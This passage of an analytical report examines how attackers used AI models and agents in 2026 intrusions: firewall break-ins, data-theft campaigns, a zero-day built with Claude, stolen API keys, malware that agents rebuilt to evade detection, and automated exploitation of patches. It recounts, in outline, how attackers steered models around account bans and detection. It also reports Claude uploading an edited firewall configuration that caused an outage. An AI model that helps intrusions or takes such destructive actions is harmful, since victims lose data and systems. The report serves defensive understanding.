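Claude contributed knowledge that the attacker apparently lacked, since Dragos saw no sign that this person understood industrial equipment. It also saved the attacker time. According to Dragos, one of the attacker's tools, a program for controlling compromised machines, went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. But Claude used well-known techniques, and a password it couldn't guess was enough to stop it, so Dragos's description of the route Claude found as "viable" seems too favorable.

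### Six hundred firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. FortiGate is a widely used brand of firewall. A firewall filters the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and often doubles as the remote-access gateway.

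The attacker got in through administration pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet, protected only by weak or commonly reused passwords. The attacker didn't exploit any vulnerability in the firewalls themselves. If Pellworth Haulage had set up its gateway this way, anyone who tried a list of common passwords could have got in, with or without AI.

The models helped mostly after the attacker had got into the firewalls. A firewall's settings contain passwords and a map of the network behind it, and the attacker used scripts written with AI to extract and organise these from hundreds of devices. The attacker then logged in to some of the internal networks, and at several organisations copied the complete database of staff credentials and targeted the backup servers. Ransomware gangs often destroy backups so that victims can't restore their files, and Amazon thought this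 attacker was preparing to do the same.

Amazon could judge the attacker's skill unusually well because this attacker, too, had left working files on an open server. It rated that skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools and automate routine tasks, but could not adapt an exploit, work out why one had failed or find another way in. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed updates or closed unnecessary connections. In one case, the attacker concluded that the victim's main systems were "well-protected". The attacker usually gave up on such targets and tried easier ones.

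Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, wrote only that the attacker had used at least two commercial AI services. Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600 Fortinet devices* reports that outside researchers identified them as Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. According to CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*, the attacker connected both to a custom program that took in reconnaissance results and returned step-by-step plans during live intrusions. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, with working credentials, and asked how to reach the machines they couldn't get into.

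Amazon found the commands in these plans technically accurate, but the attacker didn't know what to do when a network differed from the plan. A model with more freedom to react to its own failures might have done better, but an updated system would still have been an obstacle.

A different campaign against the same brand of firewall suggests how much access attackers can gain through weak passwords. OffSeq's *Inside the FortiBleed Open Directory* describes a group that reused stolen passwords, guessed others and cracked more with about 36 rented graphics processors. All of these methods are older than language models. The attackers' files contain evidence that they got into the internal networks of 918 organisations, although early reports had put the number of affected domains at 21,632. The group may also have used AI, but breaking into hundreds of firewalls is not in itself evidence that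 it did.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, which it collectively labeled GTG-50014. Each group had its own tools and methods, but Anthropic thought they were part of the same operation.

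Most of their intrusions began with exposed or lost credentials. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for keys that developers had left inside. A second program collected access tokens from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Someone with a valid token may not need a password. The operator used these keys and tokens to get in for most of the breaches that Anthropic linked to them.

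The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current in electric car chargers in customers' homes. One attacker also claimed to have reported security flaws to two of the companies they were extorting and collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000.

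An attack on a company that sells online software to other businesses may have reached the most organisations for the least effort. Such a provider often holds its customers' data or can connect to their systems. One affiliate broke into the provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Over about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's cloud from over 40 companies. Anthropic says that AI agents did "nearly all of the work". In an attack on another provider, an affiliate used Claude to understand the provider's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk, and took data from thousands of customer organisations.

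The attacker reached the 200 customers by breaking into one company and using its existing connections to them. Agents could still have made a large difference after that, because each customer might store its data differently, and someone has to work out where everything is. Anthropic describes operators who gave the AI a general goal and often didn't understand the systems it was searching.

In another case, a developer's stolen token led to full control of the victim's cloud environment (the servers and storage it rented) in roughly three hours. Anthropic doesn't explain what the token already gave access to, so it is hard to judge how impressive that is. If it carried nearly all of an administrator's rights, a competent person might have needed little longer.

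ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before these cases, so its affiliates may well have known how to do this without AI. Their skill was uneven, though. The French-speaking operator, who searched 1.8 million apps, also exposed several passwords and the address of one of their own servers.

### A hacktivist against political parties

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with companies that supply them with software. Anthropic, which calls this person GTG-50029, tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. That is at least a third, compared with about 13% for GTG-1002, but small political organisations are probably easier to break into than the large technology companies and government agencies that GTG-1002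 attacked.

The hacktivist stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. Agents copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that parties use to run campaigns. At one media outlet, the hacktivist planted code that identified thousands of visitors' browsers, and searched among them for the editorial staff.

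The attacker also built a search engine for personal data and filled it with tens of millions of entries, combining the stolen political records with earlier leaks that contained health identifiers and justice system data. They then published it on the dark web, where anyone could look up people connected to the targeted political movement by name. Much of this was ordinary software development, which language models are good at.

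This case best supports the idea that AI gives a lone attacker new abilities. The hacktivist got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented vulnerability in WordPress, a program that runs many of the world's websites, rather than relying only on passwords and old flaws. The vulnerability was a zero-day by the definitions used here. Claude helped develop the exploit and fix its errors.

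Anthropic presents the hacktivist as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced attackers. But it doesn't say what this person did for a living or had hacked before, and it isn't clear who first spotted the WordPress flaw. An experienced web developer could also have found the flaw and let Claude write the code. In another part of the attack, the hacktivist benefited from the same sort of neglect as the other attackers, because the campaign platform had left a search function open.

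### Why attackers steal AI access keys

The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on other people's AI accounts. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a paid model at the key owner's expense. For example, a haulage company whose website has a chatbot that runs on Claude needs a key for it. A hurried developer might leave a copy in the company's phone app, where anyone who takes the app apart can read it.

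A thief can sell that key on an established market. They can also use it to run their own agents, which may send thousands of requests in a single attack, and leave Pellworth with the bill. The key also hides the thief, because their requests reach Anthropic mixed in with questions about late parcels. If Anthropic notices something suspicious, it will trace the requests to Pellworth's account.

Stolen keys weaken account bans, one of the developers' main defences. Banning accounts stopped GTG-1002 from using Claude, but an attacker with a supply of stolen keys loses only one key per ban, and each ban also cuts off a paying customer. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates' stolen keys worked for about three weeks. The attacker used it to compromise a French retail chain, test the defences of an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit.

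Other groups collect keys in bulk. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes Zerofot, an operation that Gambit investigated. Zerofot's operator used OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code to build a scanner that searched the internet for files people had exposed by accident. In seven weeks from April 2026, it collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials from 1,742 machines. Some gave access to Gemini, OpenAI and Anthropic, and others to cloud services and servers.

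Criminals also steal from people looking for cheap access to AI. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 offered discounted access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and installed a program on the customers' computers that stole their real Anthropic credentials. Another attacker, GTG-50020, stole the keys of a company that works with AI developers, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never succeeded. Anthropic says all the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems, not its own.

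### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic's September 2026 report says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It gives the hacktivist and the financially motivated criminals as examples, and adds that criminal and state groups now differ mainly in what they want. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises this as the end of state hackers' skill advantage.

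An attack can be sophisticated because it requires a lot of work or rare knowledge. The cases support the claim much better for attacks that require a lot of work than for those that require rare knowledge.

| Case | Apparent skill | What the models supplied | What poor security supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | High, according to Anthropic | Scanning, help inside networks, ransom sums and notes | Vulnerable remote-access gateways |
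| Mexican agencies | Unclear; some experience likely | Most remote commands, 400 scripts, analysis of 305 servers | Old software, unchanged passwords |
| FortiGate firewalls | Low to medium, according to Amazon | Scripts, attack plans, sorting of stolen settings | Weak passwords on open administration pages |
| GTG-50014 | Mixed; the collective is experienced | Search and copying of data across many customers | Exposed keys and tokens; providers' access to customers |
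| GTG-50029 | Unknown | Help with a zero-day exploit, a search engine for personal data | Exposed AI keys and an open search function |

Attackers usually got in because of poor security. Criminals were already stealing passwords and scanning for old software before they had language models, and Anthropic acknowledges that none of the operations it describes depended on an entirely new technique. But one person could make little use of weak passwords on 600 firewalls if they had to read 600 sets of settings by hand. The models made it practical to follow up far more of these openings, so attackers may now find it worthwhile to target organisations they once ignored as too small or unusual.

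The FortiGate attacker is the best test of the claim, because Amazon had evidence of their skill apart from what they achieved. AI gave this person the output of a team but didn't let them beat a well-maintained network, as they acknowledged in their notes. The people who went deepest into difficult systems either had already shown skill, like GTG-2002, or remain unknown. In these cases, no one has publicly documented a confirmed beginner breaking into a well-defended organisation with a model's help.

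Models supply some knowledge that attackers may lack. Claude identified the industrial server in Monterrey as important, which the attacker probably wouldn't have done. In June 2026, a suspected ransomware operator who already had access to a company's systems asked Claude which databases mattered most, and it pointed to the live production database and the store of client documents. Help Net Security reports that this operator, who used Claude Sonnet 4.6, broke into six organisations.

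The same operator's attack on an Australian energy utility shows why skill still helps. Claude tried to change the firewall's settings, failed, and then uploaded an edited version of the whole configuration. After that, nobody could reach the firewall, and an outage like that is likely to be noticed. A beginner would have had no reason to suspect anything was wrong, but an experienced attacker might have stopped Claude before it caused the outage.

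These attackers were often bad at staying hidden, which is another part of sophistication. The Mexican and FortiGate attackers failed to keep their own files private, and their models evidently didn't prevent this. Gambit and Amazon could study those two cases in such detail only because the attackers were careless. A lone attacker who used the same models but secured their server might never have appeared in a report, so the public record probably makes lone attackers look clumsier than they are.

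Anthropic's selection of cases may skew the evidence in the opposite direction. It chose "the most notable and novel" cases and says they aren't typical of misuse, so they can't show how well most criminals do with Claude. The company was also planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, as the Associated Press noted in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*. It isn't obvious whether that gave Anthropic a reason to exaggerate or play down what Claude can do for attackers, because a claim that it can turn an amateur into a state-level hacker promotes the product but also draws attention to its dangers.

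The failures also depended partly on the models of the time. The FortiGate attacker was giving up on updated systems in January and February 2026. Anthropic found Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in its cyber cases up to August, but no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. These cases therefore don't show what a person of the same modest ability could do with one of the stronger models.

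## The Russian espionage operation that automated its own upkeep, 2026

The criminals and hacktivists described so far mostly wanted to copy data and publish or sell it. A spy agency may want to read someone's mail for months, so its tools have to go unnoticed that long. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products were detecting its malware and rebuilt any that was detected.

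At least one of the group's operators spoke Russian. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The SVR is separate from the military intelligence service behind Forest Blizzard. The SVR was breaking into foreign governments' systems long before language models existed, so it isn't obvious what it gained from AI.

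### What the group was after

Anthropic found more than 20 target organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. The targets included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. CyberScoop reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20, but the group may only have scanned or listed some of them. The total is probably imprecise, because the group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

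There were fewer confirmed thefts. The group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. It also took over WhatsApp accounts to export conversations in Russian and Ukrainian, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

Drone suppliers were the group's other main target. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, including the code and documentation engineers need to build on it. The attackers then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and worked out its design, parts list and suppliers, along with details of a product the company had not announced.

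The largest theft by number of records had no clear connection to Ukraine. The group stole remote-access credentials from a North African government technology authority, took over the server that managed its accounts, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic doesn't explain why the group wanted this data. Identity records are useful to any foreign intelligence service, but the group may have chosen the authority only because it was easy to break into.

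### The hotel Wi-Fi campaign

GTG-20006 targeted hotel Wi-Fi, which many officials and drone manufacturers use when they travel. The group used stolen administrator credentials to get into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and sent guests' traffic to its own servers. It then showed guests fake prompts that led them to install malware. By combining hotel records with data from the guests' devices, the group could identify people connected with Ukraine.

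On 31 July 2026, six weeks before Anthropic's report, Microsoft (2026) described this campaign and attributed it to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had seen the subgroup using AI in phishing operations since February and tampering with guest networks since early May. It wrote that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations but did not say how it measured this. Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers had got into the Wi-Fi systems, but it suspected from similarities in the equipment that they had reached services shared by several venues. This fits well with Anthropic's finding about the three Wi-Fi companies.

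The security company ReliaQuest had reported on the campaign about a week before Microsoft. *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, by Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, describes compromised equipment in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. The researchers thought the methods resembled those of APT28, the military intelligence group, although some differences suggested a less careful attacker. They concluded that the campaign was aimed at business travellers generally, since the people affected worked in fields as varied as law, retail and health care. This fits Anthropic's account if the attackers redirected every guest's traffic and looked for the interesting guests afterwards.

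The Microsoft and Anthropic reports are not fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic refers to public reporting for the link to Midnight Blizzard. But Microsoft examined the malware and the affected networks, while Anthropic saw the group's work with Claude, so the case has better support than GTG-1002, the Chinese campaign of 2025. Microsoft also saw the attackers rapidly changing their main malware, but it did not describe agents doing this automatically, so the evidence for the automated rebuilding comes from Anthropic alone.

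### How attackers replace detected tools

Much security software recognises malware by its signature, a description of a known malicious file or a distinctive part of it. A spy agency therefore writes its own tools, which no signature covers yet, and uses them until someone finds a copy. Security companies then add a signature, their customers' computers start blocking the tool, and the agency has to change or replace it.

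The SVR went through this cycle in 2020. That July, Britain and its allies published an advisory about the SVR's attacks on organisations developing Covid-19 vaccines (Nextgov, *US, UK Agencies Warn Russian Hackers Are Adapting Based on Government Advisories*, 2021). The SVR apparently reacted by changing its methods, according to *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* (2021) from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Among other changes, it started using Sliver, a free program that companies use to test their own defences.

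Another Russian state group, COLDRIVER, shows how quickly attackers can replace exposed malware. Google exposed one of the group's programs in May 2025, and according to *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (Shields, 2025), COLDRIVER was using new malware five days later. Google never saw the old program again. But one of the new programs was so awkward to operate that Google took it for a hasty stopgap. Google saw it only twice in two weeks, and COLDRIVER had a better one by early June. Shields doesn't mention AI, and notes that the group may have started on the new malware before the exposure.

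So exposure may stop a well-prepared state group for only a few days, even if the group has no known help from AI. Its programmers still have to drop other work and may produce a worse tool under pressure.

### What the agents did and what people did

GTG-20006 gave most of this work to agents. They monitored whether security products detected the malware the group had deployed. When a product detected a program, the agents modified and rebuilt it, then checked it again. They were designed to repeat this until nothing detected it. The new version then went to the servers from which victims would download it.

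Attackers had used models for parts of this before. OpenAI's *Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025) describes criminals who tried to develop malware by asking ChatGPT for help with code, including features to evade detection. GTG-20006's agents could also find out that a tool needed changing and start changing it without being asked.

Agents also did much of the other routine work. They researched and registered web addresses for phishing, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for people who fell for them. Without human involvement, scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens, which kept the group logged in, and copied files from victims' cloud storage. AI also extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

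People chose each target and directed Claude as it ran commands in victims' networks, collected credentials and moved from one machine to another. In the automated workflows, they mainly edited Claude's saved instructions for each task. The operation was therefore semi-autonomous. Its most autonomous parts were maintenance and collection, where a mistake would usually harm the group less than one made inside a ministry's network.

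More than one person was probably involved. Anthropic refers to "one of the operators", and Microsoft found that the control panel for the hotel campaign supported separate accounts for several operators. Neither company estimates how many people worked on the operation or how many it would have needed without AI.

### Who pays for a detection

Suppose the group's malware is on the payroll clerk's laptop at Pellworth Haulage and on fifty other computers, some of them in ministries. A security company finds one copy, and an analyst spends a day writing a signature that detects it. The company sends the signature to all its customers, and the attackers lose access to most of the fifty-one computers. If their programmers need two weeks to write a replacement, the analyst's one day of work has taken up ten working days of theirs and perhaps deprived them of two weeks of intelligence.

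If agents can produce a replacement overnight, the attackers pay only for some computing time, while the analyst has to find the new version and spend another day on it. Each analysis takes defenders as much work as before but achieves less, and they have to do it more often.

Anthropic first states this conclusion without reservation, writing that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders". Two sentences later, it says only that capable attackers can now get around traditional detections faster than defenders can develop them, "at least in theory".

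The caution is justified, because Anthropic describes how the system was designed to work but gives few results. It doesn't report how many rebuilds there were, how long one took, or how often the new version went undetected on a victim's computer, where a program can still be detected after passing the attackers' own checks.

Microsoft first saw two of the group's malicious files on 3 and 10 July and published their fingerprints in its report on 31 July. Microsoft's own customers may have had protection sooner, but anyone who relied on the published fingerprints was looking for files that were at least three weeks old. If the rebuilding worked as intended, the group could have replaced both by then.

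Even so, a detection is still useful after the group makes a new version. Pellworth now knows that someone broke in, and can change its passwords and look for other signs of the attacker. The group also has to get the new version onto the clerk's laptop, which is difficult if it has lost its only way in. Defenders can also use models to analyse suspicious files and draft signatures, so the analyst's work may take less time too.

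### Defences that don't depend on recognising files

Anthropic also limits its warning to "static detections alone". Many security products watch what a program does as well. An agent can change a file so that it no longer matches a signature, but a program that steals passwords still has to read them and send them somewhere. Behaviour is therefore harder to disguise, though an agent could presumably test its changes against behavioural detection too.

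Unit 42's study of AI-related malware describes a fake recipe app that at first looked legitimate because it was signed with a valid publisher's certificate. Palo Alto Networks' security product then flagged the app for its unusual publisher and its packed or encrypted contents, and a test in an isolated environment confirmed that it was malicious. The app reached more than 50 organisations but never ran successfully on a protected computer.

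This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's argument, because the study's data are older than the recent attacks and show no sign of attacks aimed at particular organisations. Unit 42 also searched for exact files, so it would miss new versions of a tool that agents rebuild after every detection, because each version is a different file.

Some defences work whatever the malware looks like. According to Capraro and colleagues, companies can block the hotel attack by routing all traffic from staff laptops through an encrypted connection to the company's network, because the hotel's equipment then can't redirect it. Microsoft recommends replacing passwords with passkeys and, when travelling, using a phone's connection instead of the hotel's Wi-Fi.

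Microsoft also recommends turning off a sign-in method that most companies rarely need. It lets people log in on a device where typing a password is awkward, such as a television, by approving the login on another device. GTG-20006 used it to trick people into approving the attackers' logins, which Anthropic calls the group's main method of getting in. Victims approve the login on a genuine Microsoft page, so there may be no malicious file to find.

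The automated upkeep was the most novel part of the operation, but some of the largest known thefts may not have depended on it. The group took the eight organisations' mail from cloud accounts it had entered with stolen tokens, and its break-in at the North African authority began with stolen credentials. Anthropic doesn't connect any particular theft to a rebuilt tool.

### What the SVR gained

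Most of the individual methods were old. Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard has been tricking people into approving logins since August 2024, and found nothing fundamentally new in the technique. A request that appears while someone is connecting to hotel Wi-Fi may be more convincing, though. APT28 had redirected traffic on compromised routers in a campaign disrupted in April 2026. The SVR had also changed its tools after being exposed, and NCSC's *SVR cyber actors adapt tactics for initial cloud access* describes how it adjusted its methods when governments and companies moved their data to the cloud.

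The most likely benefit of AI here is saved labour. A service that can already replace an exposed tool in a week can do that without AI, but it may not have enough programmers to maintain Windows malware, phone malware, a phishing platform and a control panel all at once. Agents can keep all of these working, freeing the programmers for other work. Using AI to sort the stolen data may have been just as valuable, since hundreds of gigabytes of mail are of little use until someone has found the messages that matter.

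A Chinese-linked group called SilkParasite appears to have used AI for a similar purpose. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses research by the security company Bitdefender, which found seven of the group's programs for controlling victims' computers. Two had much the same design but were written in different programming languages, so Bitdefender suspects that the group gave AI the same specification twice, though it acknowledges that the evidence isn't conclusive. A group with several unrelated tools can lose one and continue with the others. Uren expects SilkParasite to recover relatively quickly from the exposure, which would once have been a significant setback. His assessment supports Anthropic's argument from a separate case, but it is a forecast made only about a week after Bitdefender published its report.

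Using Claude also let Anthropic see the group's tools, targets and working methods, a risk the group would not have taken by using the SVR's own programmers. Anthropic shared what it learned with the authorities and other companies. It says it disrupted the operation, but the group could try its saved workflow instructions with another company's model or one it runs itself.

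## Finding and exploiting software flaws with models, three cases from 2026

Most of the attackers described so far got in with lost or exposed passwords, keys and tokens, or through flaws that others had already published. An exploit for a new flaw is more useful to an attacker because it can work even against a company with good passwords and every update installed. Anthropic writes that hacking used to be limited by a shortage of working exploits and a shortage of people skilled enough to use them. The agents that searched databases and sorted stolen mail mostly eased the shortage of people. In 2026, Anthropic and Google also reported attackers who used models to produce exploits.

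### Why working exploits used to be scarce

Finding a flaw is only the first step in making an exploit. Suppose someone notices that the software behind Pellworth Haulage's website crashes when it receives an unusual file. The crash is a nuisance, but it gives an attacker nothing to steal. To take over the server, the attacker has to turn the crash into a way of running commands, get past the protections built into modern systems, and make the exploit work on Pellworth's server as well as on a test machine. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), Spencer McIntyre, who leads exploit development at the security company VulnCheck, sees a "significant difference" between demonstrating a flaw and writing an exploit that overcomes the protections on real systems.

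How hard a flaw is to exploit depends on what kind it is. A logic flaw is a mistake in a program's rules. For example, if Pellworth's gateway requires a second login code from everyone except users on an old list that nobody deleted, an attacker only has to get onto the list, and the same trick works on every copy of the program. A memory flaw lets an attacker corrupt the data that a program holds while it runs. An exploit for a memory flaw may have to fit how a particular server arranges its memory, so it can work on one machine and fail on another.

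*PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) describes several memory flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws were so hard to exploit that they remained in plain view in PHP's code for more than a decade. The researchers, who work for the security company Wiz, thought that proving the flaws exploitable was at the edge of what people could practically do without AI.

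Attackers can skip much of the search for a flaw by waiting for a patch. To repair a flaw, the software's maker has to change the faulty lines, and anyone with the old and new versions can compare the two to find those changes. The attacker then has to study a few changed lines instead of the whole program. If the program is open source, the changes are already public.

A patch protects only those who install it. Suppose the maker of Pellworth's website software publishes one on Wednesday and Pellworth installs it the following Monday. An attacker has five days to work out what the flaw was, write an exploit and find the website. An expert who needs two weeks to do that would be too late, but if a model can do it overnight, Pellworth is exposed for most of the five days, along with every other company that waits until Monday.

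### The zero-day that Google reported in May 2026

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The exploit worked against a popular open-source program for managing computer systems through a web browser. Several well-known criminal groups had planned a mass attack with it together. Google named neither the program nor the criminals.

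The exploit let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the second check that many systems make after a user enters a password. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, but criminals trade stolen passwords in bulk, and two-factor authentication is often what prevents their use. The exploit relied on a logic flaw. The developer had assumed that certain requests could be trusted and had written an exception to the second check for them.

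Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code. The script contained far more explanatory notes than a criminal would need, and its layout resembled a textbook example. It also gave the flaw a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Security organisations score flaws once someone has reported them, so a secret flaw wouldn't have an official score. Google had "high confidence" that the attacker had used a model to find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, but did not think the model was Gemini.

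The invented score is a better clue than the tidy style that a model wrote the script. A careful programmer may write long notes, but has little reason to grade a secret exploit on an official scale. HP also relied on tidy style in 2024 when it attributed some malware scripts to AI. Neither clue shows who found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

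Google's argument that a model found the flaw rests mostly on what models are good at. Conventional testing tools look for crashes and known dangerous patterns in the code. They would probably miss this flaw, because the program was doing exactly what its developer had written. A model can read the code, work out what rule the developer intended, and notice an exception that contradicts it. An attentive person can do that too, so the evidence that a model discovered the flaw is weaker than the evidence that it wrote the exploit, which is good.

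Google told the program's maker about the flaw and says it disrupted the criminals' operation. Its report says the discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* is equally cautious. The report also refers to an attacker "using" the exploit, but it describes the mass attack only as a plan and mentions no victims. The criminals may have tried the exploit on a few systems before the planned attack, or they may never have used it.

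The French-speaking hacktivist's WordPress exploit is a better-documented example of a zero-day developed with a model. It worked on real websites, and Anthropic could see Claude helping to write and test it, whereas Google had only the finished script in its case.

State groups were also interested in this work. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published vulnerabilities (n-days) and check exploits for them. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Other attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude containing more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports from a Chinese website, which could help a model recognise similar mistakes in new code. Most of this activity involved n-days or research, and Google does not connect it to particular break-ins.

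### GTG-10007 and its search for zero-days

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group, GTG-10007, that had set up an almost continuous search for new flaws. Its members were Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two were computing undergraduates at a university in the province.

The students already had some experience. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Their case suggests that, with a model, a few people at the start of their careers could run a research programme that would previously have needed a staff of specialists, but it doesn't show that any student could use a model to find zero-days.

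The group targeted about 50 organisations in education, retail, energy, technology, healthcare, finance, manufacturing and government. Anthropic describes three successes. The group copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company, gained enough access to a retailer's systems to show that it could change them, and took names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

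Claude did different jobs for the group at once. Some agents surveyed foreign governments' networks while others developed malware. A fleet of 13 agents collected public material on a schedule, including US military documents and contract notices, and another process summarised it in the style of intelligence reports. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions so Claude could resume where it had stopped. Parts of the research and collection continued while the operators were away.

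#### From a possible flaw to a break-in

The group looked for flaws mainly in network appliances, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, and in security software. Claude examined a product's code, suggested where it might be vulnerable, wrote an exploit and tried it on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory. If the exploit failed, Claude revised it and tried again. The group kept the exploits that worked. One of these workflows produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings in a single month".

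That figure doesn't show that the group found a dozen new ways into companies. Suppose the group was studying the brand of gateway that Pellworth uses, and Claude reported that one of its pages let people in without checking their password. Claude may have misread the code. If the flaw is real, the maker may already know about it, in which case it isn't a zero-day. If the maker doesn't know, an exploit might still work only with the settings on the laboratory copy. An exploit that would work on Pellworth's gateway still does no damage until somebody uses it.

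The findings at GTG-10007 had reached different points along this path:

| Stage | What Anthropic reports about GTG-10007 |
|---|---|
| Possible | More than a dozen findings in network appliances in one month |
| Validated in the group's laboratory | Several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and working exploits for several families of appliances |
| Tried on real targets | Attempts against the same families of appliances at government organisations in several countries |
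| Successful against a victim | No break-in that Anthropic attributes to a new flaw |

The laboratory tests make the second row much stronger than the first. They also address the problem GTG-1002 had in 2025, when Claude often reported discoveries that turned out to be false. GTG-10007 instructed its agents to require evidence for their findings, presumably because it had seen false findings too. But the group validated the findings itself, and Anthropic mentions no confirmation by the products' makers. It's also unclear how many of the working exploits were for new flaws and how many for old ones.

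When people did take part in a break-in, they followed up openings the automated search had found, or used weak passwords, stolen credentials and exposed administration pages. Anthropic doesn't give the share of each. If the ordinary openings were enough for most victims, the group had little reason to risk a zero-day, since each use gives defenders a chance to discover it.

The choice of victims is puzzling. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and the collected material matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. Yet the company says the operators concentrated their hands-on hacking "exclusively on domestic China victims". Either the automated workflows took the Southeast Asian agency's records, or Anthropic's statements don't quite agree. The students may have been practising on companies close to home, or working for more than one customer. Anthropic does not explain the choice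 of victims or say that the Chinese state directed the group.

Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity, but the group kept the exploits it already had. In May, Google had told the maker of the affected program about the flaw, so the maker could fix it for everyone. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but does not say whether the makers of these security products and appliances learned what GTG-10007 had found.

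Despite this case, Anthropic argues in its report that AI is more dangerous when used throughout an intrusion than when used to mass-produce exploits, because it lets attackers work faster and on more targets with fewer people. The three successes fit that view, as none is known to have needed a zero-day.

### exploit_agent, a system that attacks from patches

The operators of a system called exploit_agent relied on software makers to find flaws, whereas GTG-10007 tried to find them before anyone else. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the system on 16 November 2026, after investigators found it on a staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen files. The operators had left the server exposed, as the attackers of Mexican agencies and FortiGate firewalls had done with theirs.

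The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch. Its agents try to work out which flaw the patch fixes, draft an exploit and run it. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the system was connected to several models, including frontier models and others that ran locally, so account bans might only slow it down. Security teams also routinely compare two versions of a program, so an AI company might not find that step suspicious.

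The attackers had written comments in Russian in the system's files. Google did not name a group or a government, and the language alone is weak evidence of who the attackers were. Data about victims pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

#### What is known of its success

The server held data stolen from victims, so some attack had succeeded, but it is less clear that exploit_agent carried it out. The same server contained scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs hidden on a web server that let an attacker send it commands. Attackers used both methods long before language models, and a person with these scripts could have stolen the data without the agents' help.

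One of the scripts removed webshells that other attackers had planted, which is useful only on websites that someone else has already broken into. At least some of the expected victims were therefore probably poorly secured. Breaking into such sites doesn't necessarily mean the system can exploit a flaw before a company that installs patches within a day or two has fixed it.

A comment in a configuration file also called the system a "pilot", which suggests that the attackers were still testing it. Google says it observed attackers using such tools to exploit flaws automatically, so its account goes beyond how the software was meant to work. But Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, doesn't give the number of victims, a success rate or an example of a patch that the system turned into a break-in. Without a success rate, readers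 can't tell whether the system worked on one patch in two or one in a hundred.

Google thought such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect. Criminals whose system attacks every unpatched website it can find may not need to avoid detection, since they can lose one site and move to the next, but a spy agency would have to be more careful.

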